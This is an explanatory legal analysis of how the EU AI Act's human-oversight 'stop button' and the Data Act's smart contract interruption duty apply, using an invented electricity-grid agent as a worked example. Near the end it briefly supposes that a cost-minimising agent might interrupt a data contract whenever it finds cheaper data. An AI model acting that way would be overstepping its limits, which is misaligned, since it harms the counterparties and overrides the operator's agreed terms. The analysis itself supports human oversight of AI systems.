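# Stopping an automated system under EU law: the AI Act's stop button and the Data Act's smart contract interruption duty

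## The two provisions and when they apply

Two European Union regulations require a way to stop certain automated systems. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 14(4)(e), the stop-button provision, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state. The Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, governs access to data and its use. Its Article 36(1)(b), the interruption provision, requires sellers of software that uses smart contracts for data sharing to ensure that those contracts can be terminated and interrupted. Anyone drafting such a requirement has to settle which systems it covers, who builds the stop, who may use it, what state the system ends up in, and how an outsider can check compliance.

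In an invented example, a network operator runs an AI agent, the grid agent, to keep an electricity transformer below its limit. The agent forecasts the load from household meter readings, and when the forecast comes too close to the limit, it orders car chargers and batteries to draw less power. It buys the readings through a smart contract, which releases a payment each time a batch of data arrives. Both the agent and the contract run automatically, but the AI Act governs stopping the agent and the Data Act governs stopping the contract.

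### What each provision requires

Under Article 14(4) of the AI Act, the system must reach its professional user in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The fifth is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state", according to the official wording reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

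The AI Act allows a stop button or a similar procedure. Intervening and interrupting are different acts: a control-room engineer who raises the grid agent's safety margin has intervened, and one who halts the agent has interrupted it. The Act joins the two with "or" but leaves open who chooses between them. If the overseer chooses when the need arises, the system must offer both. If the company that designs the system chooses, it could offer only one. Grammatically, the safe state, roughly a condition in which the stopped system does no unacceptable harm, applies to the halt. The Act prescribes no outcome for an intervention that leaves the system running.

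Article 36(1)(b) of the European Union's *Data Act* (2023) requires a mechanism to "terminate the continued execution of transactions". It also requires the smart contract to include internal functions that can "reset or instruct the contract to stop or interrupt the operation". A switch outside the contract, such as a way to cut off the server it runs on, meets the first requirement at most, because the second concerns functions inside the code. The main stated aim is to prevent future accidental executions.

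Interruption suspends the contract and allows it to resume later, while termination ends it permanently. If the grid agent's operator sees payments going out for corrupted meter readings, it will want to interrupt the contract while it investigates the fault, and may want to terminate it afterwards. "Reset" is a third operation, which the Data Act does not define.

Article 36(1)(b) has no counterpart to the AI Act's overseer and does not specify who gives the order to stop. Only recital 104, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, connects stopping with the mutual consent of the parties. The provision also has no counterpart to the AI Act's safe state. It uses the word "safe" to describe the act of termination and interruption, not the condition of the contract or the parties once the program has stopped. For example, if an interruption occurs after the operator has paid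 but before the readings arrive, the program has stopped as required, but the operator has neither its money nor its data.

### The people and things involved

A high-risk AI system is one that the AI Act subjects to its strictest product requirements, either because of its use or because of the product it is part of. Annex III lists the uses, and Annex I lists the laws that cover the products, such as lifts and medical devices. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to watch the system and stop it if necessary; the Act has no single word for this person. In the example, a software company is the provider, the network operator is the deployer, and the engineer on shift is the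 overseer.

Article 2(39) of the Data Act defines a smart contract as a computer program that automatically executes all or part of an agreement, using a series of electronic records and protecting their integrity and chronological order. The definition is technology-neutral, so it is not limited to programs that run on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies with which many people associate the term. Recital 104 mentions a connection to an electronic ledger only as a possibility.

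The duty falls first on the vendor, meaning the seller of an application that uses smart contracts. If there is no vendor, it falls on the person whose business involves deploying smart contracts for others. A data-sharing agreement is an agreement to make data available, which the smart contract carries out. The 43 definitions in Article 2 include neither "vendor" nor "data sharing agreement", so both meanings come from the context of Article 36. For the grid agent, the vendor is the company that sold the data-purchase application, and the agreement is between the network operator and the supplier of meter readings.

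Article 36 sets out "essential requirements", a term from European product law. An essential requirement states the result a product must achieve but not how to engineer it. At the Commission's request, standards bodies then write technical documents called harmonised standards. A product that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems work the same way, which is why neither provision contains a response time, a circuit diagram or a test procedure.

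As a working definition, an autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and carrying them out through tools such as other software or physical controls. The AI Act has only just begun to mention agents by name. The signed text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, adds an annex of codes that show which kinds of AI an assessment body is competent to examine. One code covers emerging technologies that fit no other code, "including Agentic AI". The regulation also revises the Act's list of definitions, but those changes concern safety components and company sizes. The stop-button provision therefore applies to an agent only if the agent fits the general category of high-risk AI system.

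### The neighbouring requirements

The stop button is the last item in a list, and it depends on the others. Under points (a) to (d) of Article 14(4), the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
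- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it has produced.

An engineer who cannot tell a cold evening's load from a faulty forecast has no reason to press anything, however good the button.

Point (d) comes closest to the stop in point (e), and it may be enough for a system that only makes recommendations, because the human can ignore them. The grid agent's output, however, is a command that has already reached the chargers. Reversing it means sending another command, and by then the agent may have sent several more. Only point (e) acts on the operation itself, so for agents, points (a) to (d) cannot replace it.

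The paragraphs around the list require oversight to be effective throughout the period of use and to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. The provider can build them in where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. In principle, a more autonomous system calls for stronger means of oversight, but the European Commission's text contains no scale for measuring autonomy. Under Article 14(5), a deployer using remote biometric identification may, with some exceptions, act on a match only after two competent people have confirmed it, but stopping a system does not require a second person.

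Article 36(1) sets four requirements besides the interruption provision. Point (a) requires access control and a very high degree of robustness against functional errors and manipulation by third parties. Under point (c), when someone has to terminate or deactivate a contract, it must be possible to archive the transaction data, logic and code so that an auditor can later reconstruct what happened. Point (d) requires access control too, which must be rigorous both in the contract and in the layer that governs it. Point (e) requires consistency with the data-sharing agreement. The Bundesnetzagentur (the German network regulator) summarises the requirements in *Smart contract*, which has only four headings and leaves out consistency, so a vendor who works from it will miss that requirement.

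A stop function is also a weakness, because anyone who can freeze the grid agent's data purchases can cut off data the agent needs. Points (a) and (d) are meant to keep unauthorised people from using that function. Point (e) requires consistency with the agreement. If the agreement allows the data supplier to suspend deliveries only after a month's notice, a function that lets the supplier suspend them at once will be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Article 14(4) has no equivalent of the archiving rule or the access rules, and the AI Act deals with record-keeping and cybersecurity separately, in Articles 12 and 15.

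### The dates

The duties in a European regulation bind only from the date it applies, which can be later than the date it enters into force. The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. Its Article 50 postpones or limits some parts, including the design duty for connected products and the rules on unfair terms in older contracts, but it makes no exception for smart contracts and gives no grace period to those already running on that date. A vendor would therefore be unwise to assume that its older software is exempt.

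The stop-button provision is in force but does not yet apply. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, with a further year for systems that fall under the product laws. Standards and national authorities were late, and on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed more time in one of two omnibus proposals. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) distinguishes the proposal on the AI rules from the one on data and cybersecurity rules. The data and cybersecurity proposal would repeal Article 36 of the Data Act, but it has not become law. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks up its changes to the Act.

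The proposal on AI became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as published, sets two new dates. The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, often called stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I, mostly AI embedded in products. Annex III lists electricity supply, so the earlier date applies to the grid agent if it qualifies by that route.

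The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. Its numbered changes skip from Article 11 to Article 17, and the Commission's consolidated copy, which marks new and amended passages, marks none in Article 14. The amendment did change which systems Article 14 will cover. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws already protect people at least as well as Articles 9 to 15 do. For such products, the Commission can limit the application of those articles, including the stop-button provision. Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery at all. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

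Under the revised Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the date of application. According to Recital 39 of the EU's amending regulation, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A provider that puts its first grid agent into service in November 2027 could therefore sell identical ones for years without meeting Article 14. This exemption may be of limited use for agents, since a provider that keeps replacing the underlying model will probably not have an unchanged design for long. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

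So in December 2026, the contract through which the network operator's agent buys data must already have a stop, but the agent that controls the chargers does not need one under the AI Act for another year.

| | Stop-button provision (AI Act, Article 14(4)(e)) | Interruption provision (Data Act, Article 36(1)(b)) |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | The provider, who must supply a system that the deployer's overseer can stop | The vendor of the application or, if there is none, the professional who deploys smart contracts for others |
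| Object | A high-risk AI system in use | A smart contract that executes a data-sharing agreement |
| Action required | Enable the overseer to intervene, or to interrupt by a stop button or similar procedure | Ensure a mechanism to terminate transactions, and internal functions to reset, stop or interrupt |
| End state | A halt in a safe state | None prescribed; the aim is to avoid accidental executions |
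| Status | In force; applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) | Has applied since 12 September 2025; repeal proposed |

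## Deciding whether a system is covered

Two independent tests determine whether a company must provide a stop function. The AI Act test depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do. The Data Act test depends on what kind of agreement a program carries out and who supplied the program to whom.

### The AI Act test

The provider has to classify its system before selling it or putting it into service. There are four steps:

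1. Check that the software is an AI system under Article 3(1). It must infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Software that only applies rules its programmers wrote out drops out here.
2. Check the product route in Article 6(1). A system is high-risk if it is a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product requires a third-party assessment.
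3. Check the listed uses in Annex III, under Article 6(2). The annex has eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice, and only the specific uses named within each area count.
4. If the system has a listed use, check whether the exemption in Article 6(3) applies. Systems that are high-risk by the product route cannot use it.

The most detailed guide to these steps is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (DLA Piper, 2026). The draft also predates the amending regulation, which rewrote the definition of "safety component", a term on which much of the draft depends, so anyone relying on the draft should check it against the amended Act.

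Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) ties to what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Adding a human to the process does not change that purpose, and the European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as grounds for exempting them. If the grid agent is high-risk, it stays high-risk even when an engineer confirms every command.

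Electricity supply comes under point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, but Article 6(1b) covers them again if their failure would endanger health and safety. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, Article 6(1a) and two related provisions apply only from 2 August 2028. The rules for Annex III systems start eight months earlier, so until August 2028 providers would have to rely on the definition alone.

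The Commission's draft guidelines are narrower than the definition. Under the draft, a system counts as a safety component of critical infrastructure only if it performs one of six safety functions, such as detecting dangerous conditions or triggering a safe stop, and protects the infrastructure directly. This excludes systems that have another purpose but would do damage if they failed. For example, the Commission accepts that a malfunction in software that forecasts grid imbalances could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it does not classify the software as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. This result is debatable under the part of the definition that concerns failure, and the regulation prevails over the guidelines.

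The draft adds another condition: the system's user must be an entity that a Member State has identified as critical under Directive (EU) 2022/2557, on the resilience of critical entities. The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from that directive. The definition covers assets, networks and systems necessary for an essential service and does not mention identification, so a court might not follow the Commission. The condition may also be hard to apply, because the provider must classify the system before sale and may not know which customers have been identified as critical. The Commission answers that providers can choose to comply anyway, and that a critical entity can require compliance in its purchasing terms without revealing why. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the category "a narrow gateway".

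### The exemption, and why profiling defeats it

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
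- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system needs to meet only one of these conditions, though the Commission wants each read narrowly. They are meant for systems that do not materially influence a decision. For example, software that scans visa files, sorts them into fixed folders and marks duplicates can qualify. It cannot qualify if it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because it is then evaluating the case. A tool that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome is not. The provider assesses this itself, but it must document its reasoning before the system reaches the market and register the system in an EU database.

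An agent that carries out its own decisions will rarely fit any of the four grounds for exemption. Its provider also cannot split it into modules and claim the exemption for each. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission assesses linked components as one system where they together serve a high-risk purpose, and it gives agentic systems as an example. Another paragraph of the draft appears to deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system. But the draft also keeps the exemption available for procedural or preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision. The final guidelines should clarify which rule applies to components such as a document-sorting tool that an agent calls.

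A system with a listed use that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption and is always high-risk, however minor its task. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability, behaviour or movements. The rule probably exists because a profile is already an assessment of the person, and whoever makes the final decision will find it hard to ignore.

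The Commission gives the example of a recruitment tool that looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring decisions. That task could fit the exemption for detecting patterns, but the tool is high-risk because it also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics. Customs software that assesses consignments by container number and route does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods. Software that uses meter readings to forecast the total load on a transformer does not profile anyone either, but software that uses them to predict when a particular family will be out, so that it can turn down their heating, does.

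### Agents without a declared purpose

A general-purpose agent is hard to classify by its purpose, because the same product can book a flight and rank job applicants. The European Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model enough to cover agents, though it describes its thinking as preliminary in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*

Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system will be high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. The provider of a capable agent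 therefore has to rule out high-risk uses clearly in all its materials or build the agent to meet the high-risk requirements, including a stop button.

Without this approach, a provider could avoid the requirements by leaving the purpose blank, and an agent that can do almost anything would face lighter duties than a tool built only to rank applicants. That is a good practical argument, but the legal argument is weaker. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose by what the provider intends and specifies, and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for foreseeable uses outside that purpose. A provider whose materials never mention recruitment could object that the Commission has turned a foreseeable use into an intended one. The objection is much weaker if the provider advertises its agent for any office task, because Article 3(12) expressly includes sales materials.

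If the provider excludes high-risk uses, responsibility can move to the customer. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. A network company that connected a general office agent to its customers' heat pumps could end up in this position. The original provider would normally have to supply documentation and technical access, but under the amended Article 25(2) it owes neither if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The network company would then have to meet the stop-button provision for software it did not write and might not be able to inspect.

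### The Data Act test

The interruption provision has a shorter test, with no list of uses and no assessment of risk:

1. Check that the program is a smart contract, which executes an agreement automatically using a protected series of electronic records.
2. Check that the agreement is one to make data available. A program that pays for electricity or paper is outside Article 36, however automatic it is.
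3. Check that there is a vendor or, failing that, someone who deploys such contracts for others professionally.

Article 36, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Essential requirements regarding smart contracts for executing data sharing agreements*, is not quite consistent about which vendors it covers. Paragraph 1 places the requirements on the vendor of "an application using smart contracts", while paragraph 2 requires "the vendor of a smart contract" to assess conformity. A company that sells only the contract code, for customers to build into their own applications, fits paragraph 2 better. The difference is probably a drafting error, but such a company should not assume so.

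The third step leaves out contracts that a firm writes for its own use. If the network company's own programmers write the contract that buys its meter data, there is no vendor, and the company does not deploy contracts for others, so nobody has to provide a way to stop the contract. It could still make as many mistaken payments as one from a vendor. Recital 104 shows that the omission is deliberate, at least for contracts developed in-house exclusively for internal use.

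The in-house contract is probably outside Article 36, because "for others" more naturally describes a service, such as that of a consultant who sets up contracts for clients. One could argue that the network company also deploys the contract for the meter-data supplier, which depends on it to get paid, and that "internal use" is an odd description of a program that moves money between two companies. But a data purchase always involves a second party, so on that reading every data-sharing contract would be deployed "for others", and the words would exclude nothing.

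The first step is also open to dispute, because many companies use ordinary software to automate access to data. For example, a web gateway might check whether a customer has paid, release a file and record the event in a time-stamped log that nobody can alter. On a broad reading, this gateway is a smart contract because it carries out part of an agreement automatically and keeps a secure series of records. The definition does not require a blockchain, and a faulty gateway can release data by mistake just as a faulty blockchain program can.

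On a narrower reading, the program must use the records to execute the agreement. A log that only describes what has already happened does not count, so a gateway that would work equally well without its log is not a smart contract. The rest of Article 36 gives this reading some support, because it requires access controls "at the governance and smart contract layers", which suits a program on a shared ledger better than a gateway with a customer database. The narrower reading also gives proper weight to the word "using". But a gateway that releases files only after checking a secured chain of payment records would be a smart contract on either reading, and its vendor should provide a stop. Repeal would make the question moot, but the Data Act amendments were still under negotiation when the law firm Greenberg Traurig reviewed them in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data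 Act*.

### Applying the tests to the grid agent

The grid agent and its figures are invented. The network company's transformer has a limit of 10 megawatts (MW), but on some evenings the unmanaged load would reach 11.5 MW. To protect the transformer, the agent has to remove 1.5 MW of load, which it does by sending 60 commands a minute to 4,000 batteries and heat pumps. That is an average of 375 watts per device. The example leaves out car chargers from here on. A smart contract supplied by a vendor buys the agent's meter data for 24 hours at €200 an hour, or €4,800 in all.

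The agent is an AI system because it infers from the readings which commands to send. It is stand-alone software, not part of an Annex I product, so the product route does not apply and the remaining route is point 2 of Annex III. The provider's instructions describe the agent's purpose as preventing overload damage to the transformer, which is a safety function under the amended definition. This purpose also matches one of the six functions in the draft guidelines, controlling or limiting physical damage by directly protecting the infrastructure. The example assumes that a Member State has identified the network company as a critical entity. None of the four exemptions applies, because the agent chooses which commands to send and sends them. The stop-button provision will therefore apply unless the agent is already on the market when the rules start.

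The example also assumes that no separate system would prevent the damage. This assumption is needed because the European Commission wants providers to consider any backup system that protects the infrastructure directly and could prevent the damage. A real transformer may well have a relay that disconnects it when it overheats, and a provider could argue that the relay, not the agent, is the safety component.

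Calling the agent an optimisation tool would not reliably take it out of the class. The draft excludes software that optimises a grid by forecasting demand, but only because other systems handle the core safety functions. The definition also covers components whose failure endangers property, and if the grid agent failed on a busy evening, the load would rise to 11.5 MW.

The draft is less clear about software that only advises. It classifies a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on matters such as load distribution, but excludes one that detects anomalies so that a human operator can check them. Both descriptions could fit the same product. The human check is an odd basis for distinguishing them, because the Commission has already said that human involvement does not affect classification. This difficulty does not arise for the grid agent, because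 it sends commands itself.

The Data Act test is simpler to apply. The program automatically pays for each batch of readings using a secured series of records, the agreement is to make meter data available, and a vendor sold the application. The vendor must therefore already provide the network company with a smart contract that meets the interruption provision.

### Three variants

Changing the facts gives the other possible results:

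| System | AI Act | Data Act | Stop required under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent | High-risk: safety component in electricity supply | Vendor's smart contract buys data | Both |
| Office-supplies agent | AI system, but no high-risk use | Buys goods, not data | Neither |
| Credit-scoring agent | High-risk: evaluates people's creditworthiness | No smart contract | AI Act only |
| Fixed-rule data-payment contract | Not an AI system | Vendor's smart contract buys data | Data Act only |

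The office-supplies agent tracks a company's stock of paper and toner, compares prices and places orders. It is not high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III does not list purchasing and the agent is not part of a regulated product. Even if it pays through a smart contract, the agreement is for goods, so Article 36 of the Data Act does not apply. The result under the AI Act depends on how the provider describes the product. If the provider sold the same software as an assistant for any business task, without excluding uses such as recruitment, the Commission's approach to general-purpose systems would make it high-risk.

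The credit-scoring agent collects information about loan applicants through an ordinary subscription to a credit bureau and gives each applicant a score. Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. The exemption does not apply even if a loan officer makes the final decision, because scoring someone's finances from their personal data is profiling. A system that scores only companies is outside point 5(b), and the European Commission says the same of checks on an owner who backs a company loan. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, but it also says that a system using only business data to score an unincorporated small business does not evaluate a natural person. That distinction will be difficult to apply to a self-employed plumber who uses a single bank account for both business and personal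 transactions.

The fixed-rule contract covers the same data purchase as the grid agent example, but an analyst at the network company orders the readings. The vendor's program pays €200 whenever a complete hourly batch arrives. The program follows a written rule and infers nothing, so it is not an AI system, but the Data Act still requires the vendor to provide a way to interrupt and terminate it. If the vendor added a model that scored the quality of each batch and set the price accordingly, the program would become an AI system, but not a high-risk one, so the Data Act would remain the only source of a stop duty. If the network company's own programmers had written the contract for internal use, neither regulation would require a way to stop it.

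## Who must build the stop and who may use it

The company that must provide a stop function often isn't the one allowed to use it. The AI Act divides four roles among the provider, the deployer and the overseer: building the function, having the power to use it, having a duty to use it, and being responsible if it fails. The Data Act requires the vendor to build the function and makes the vendor responsible for it, but doesn't specify who may or must use it.

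### Building the stop and assigning the overseer

Article 16(a) of the AI Act requires the provider to ensure that a high-risk system meets the design requirements, including Article 14, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The provider can build the stop into the system or identify a measure for the deployer to put in place. For the grid agent, a built-in stop could be a button on the control-room screen. A measure for the deployer could be a procedure by which the network company revokes the agent's access to the batteries and heat pumps. The provider must work out that procedure before the sale. Merely telling the network company to arrange some way of stopping the agent would not be enough.

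Opinions differ on whether the deployer must then put the measure in place. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it need not. They say the general duty to follow the provider's instructions "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms", and that the monitoring duty requires only passive observation and, when risks arise, suspension. Spain's AI supervisory agency, in a non-binding guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025), reads Article 14(3) to mean that the provider supplies the measures and the deployer must implement them.

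The wording reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26* favours the Spanish view. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use the system according to its instructions. Article 26(3) preserves their freedom to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This freedom to decide how to implement the measures would make little sense if deployers could ignore them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of overseeing agents, also rejects the idea that oversight depends on the deployer's goodwill.

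The objection is stronger when the instructions are vague, because a deployer can follow them by doing very little. A provider that relies on the network company to revoke the agent's access should therefore state who revokes it, in which system and by what steps.

The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters most for a stop, but the Act does not define it. If the engineer on shift has to phone a manager for permission before halting the grid agent, the manager holds the authority, and the company has assigned the wrong person. The overseer also needs support because somebody may have to manage the transformer's load by hand once the agent is off.

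### "Enabled, as appropriate and proportionate"

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do the five things it lists. The word "enabled" means that the provider only has to give overseers the ability to do them. The provider has still complied if a trained engineer sees a clear warning and decides not to press a working button. A provider whose button works only from its own office has not complied, because the engineer cannot use it.

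The rest of the phrase is harder to interpret. It comes before all five points, so it could govern only how the provider supplies each ability, or also whether the provider must supply it at all. The second reading is plausible for some systems. If a credit-scoring tool produces one score and does nothing more, the loan officer can ignore the score, and a stop button adds little. On the first reading, the tool still needs a stop, but a simple menu command might be enough.

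AESIA goes further than either reading requires by calling for a mechanism for immediate deactivation whatever the level of human involvement. Article 14 does not contain the word "immediate". The disagreement hardly matters for the grid agent, because Article 14(3) ties the oversight measures to the system's risks and autonomy, and the agent sends a command every second without human approval. A provider could use proportionality to justify a cheaper stop but would struggle to justify having no stop at all.

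AESIA's guide also lets the deployer decide how much autonomy the system gets, while the provider builds the mechanisms each level needs. For high-risk uses, the agency usually recommends that a person validate every action, as a doctor would with each dose proposed by an insulin pump. To do that, the engineer would have to approve 60 commands a minute, so the network company will probably let the agent act first and have people correct it afterwards. AESIA is wary of that arrangement because the effects may be hard to reverse. The provider does not choose the level of autonomy, so it should design the stop for the highest level it offers.

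### The duty to stop

Article 14 enables the overseer to stop the system but does not oblige that person to do so. That duty falls on the deployer, which must suspend use under Article 26(5) if it has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer does not have to wait for harm or be certain of the cause. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, without undue delay.

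Suspending use requires more than pressing the stop button. An engineer who halts the grid agent and restarts it five minutes later, with the fault still unexplained, has used the stop function, but the company has not suspended use. The Act sets no explicit deadline for the suspension, because "without undue delay" grammatically applies to the duty to inform. It would be strange to require prompt notice but allow a delay in halting the system, so a deployer should treat the suspension as at least equally urgent.

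The deployer monitors the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If the instructions list no warning signs, the network company may not recognise that it has a reason to stop the system.

The provider has a separate duty to act when it has reason to consider that its system does not comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. If the grid agent's provider discovers that the stop button fails in one version, it must act even if no customer has needed the button yet.

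A provider with remote access could disable the agent, although the Act does not require such access. Doing so on a cold evening would remove 1.5 MW of load reduction at a time the engineer had not chosen. Article 20 requires the provider to inform deployers but does not expressly require advance notice. The words "as appropriate" allow a planned handover, which the supply contract should set out.

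### When a customer becomes the provider

The duty to build the stop can move to another company. Under *Article 25* of the AI Act, anyone who puts their own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market takes on the provider's obligations. So does anyone who substantially modifies such a system, if it remains high-risk. If the network company relabelled the grid agent and offered it to neighbouring networks, the company would become the provider. The Act allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently after a rebranding, but doesn't provide for this after a substantial modification.

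A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A change to the stop itself can qualify. If the network company reroutes the stop command through software that requires two managers' approval, the engineer may no longer be able to halt the agent, and the company may have become the provider responsible for restoring that ability.

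Agents complicate this test because their behaviour can change without a new release. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Maran, Gealy and Bisconti, 2026) identifies the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification as a compliance problem specific to agents. Article 25 helps a little in allocating roles because it applies to someone who makes a modification. If the grid agent's behaviour drifts on its own, the network company has not modified it, and the provider probably keeps its role. If the company connects a new tool or rewrites the agent's standing instructions, it has made a change, and the outcome depends on what the provider had planned for.

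The original provider must give its successor documentation, technical access, and information about known limitations and failure modes. Providers that ruled out high-risk uses are exempt, but this exception hardly applies to a system that was high-risk from the start. A company that inherits a stop function it did not write can therefore ask the original provider how it can fail.

### Mutual consent under the Data Act

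Under Article 36 of the Data Act, the vendor of a smart contract takes responsibility for its compliance by declaring that it conforms. The parties decide who may stop the contract. According to recital 104, the interruption requirement "implies mutual consent by the parties to the data sharing agreement". A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot add a condition to it, and recital 104 does not specify when the parties must consent or to what.

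On a strict reading, both parties would have to approve every stop when it is needed, which would work badly in an emergency. Suppose the network company discovers at 7 pm that the meter readings are corrupted, and the only person at the supplier who can approve a stop returns at 9 am. The contract would pay €2,800 for another 14 hours of useless data.

The company might recover the money later, but other mistakes cannot be undone. If the supplier noticed that its batches contained the names and addresses of households, every further delivery would disclose more personal data while the supplier waited for the network company's approval. A party that profited from an error could also refuse to let the other stop it. Both outcomes are hard to reconcile with Article 36(1)(b)'s aim of avoiding accidental executions.

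The recital makes more sense if it refers to consent given in advance. When concluding the data-sharing agreement, the parties would agree who may stop the contract and on what grounds. The word "implies" fits consent that the agreement already contains, and the vendor must in any case keep the program consistent with the agreement.

Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act for smart contract operators?* (2023), written before the Act's text was final, says the Act appears to assume that one of the two parties can operate the switch. The firm adds that nobody may have that control on a fully decentralised blockchain, though it has seen few commercial systems of that kind.

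The same recital leaves contract law unaffected. A party may therefore be able to stop the program without having the right to stop performing the agreement. If a supplier interrupts deliveries without a ground in the agreement, it is in breach even if the interruption function worked as the Data Act requires.

### Stopping for advantage

The grid agent's overseer doesn't need consent from anyone outside the network company to stop the agent, and there is usually no opposing party whose deal the stop would disrupt. A smart contract, however, connects two businesses with conflicting interests, so either could use a unilateral stop to get better terms.

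For example, the supplier could interrupt deliveries at 5 pm on a cold day and offer to resume at €400 an hour. The network company needs the readings to keep the load below 10 MW and has no time to find another source. Six hours at the new price would cost it an extra €1,200. Equally, if the network company needed readings only for the evening peak, it could take six hours of data and then terminate the contract, avoiding €3,600 of the €4,800 it had agreed to pay. Either side could say that it had suspected a fault.

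Requiring both parties to approve every stop would prevent this, but it would bring back the problem of the emergency at 7 pm. A better agreement would let either party interrupt the contract alone, for a short fixed period and on listed grounds such as corrupted data or a security breach, but allow termination only by both parties together or by a court. The contract would hold payments during the interruption and record who ordered it and why.

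Some parties would still use the stop opportunistically, because even two hours without readings could do damage on a cold evening. A party that stopped without good grounds should therefore compensate the other for the loss the missing data caused, which may be much more than the price of the data.

The Data Act also limits one-sided terms. Hogan Lovells' *EU Data Act* explains that Article 13 applies a fairness check to contracts between businesses where they regulate rights and obligations over data from connected products such as heat pumps. According to the recitals to the European Commission's (2025) model contract terms, the check covers terms that one party has imposed on the other, including terms on remedies and the termination of data-related obligations. A clause that lets only the supplier stop, at any time and without a reason, would be an obvious candidate if the network company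 could only accept or refuse it. The check is less useful against a clause that the two companies negotiated.

Article 36 does not require a human to hold the power to stop. The network company could give that power to the grid agent, which might react to a corrupted batch within seconds. But an agent instructed to keep costs down might also interrupt the contract whenever it found cheaper data. The company should therefore let the agent interrupt the contract only on the agreed grounds and allow only a person to terminate it.

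### The agent's supply chain

The case considered so far involves one company that supplies the agent and another that uses it. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles. An agent's chain usually begins with the developer of a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many tasks. Another company builds the agent around the model, and a deployer uses that agent to deal with counterparties.

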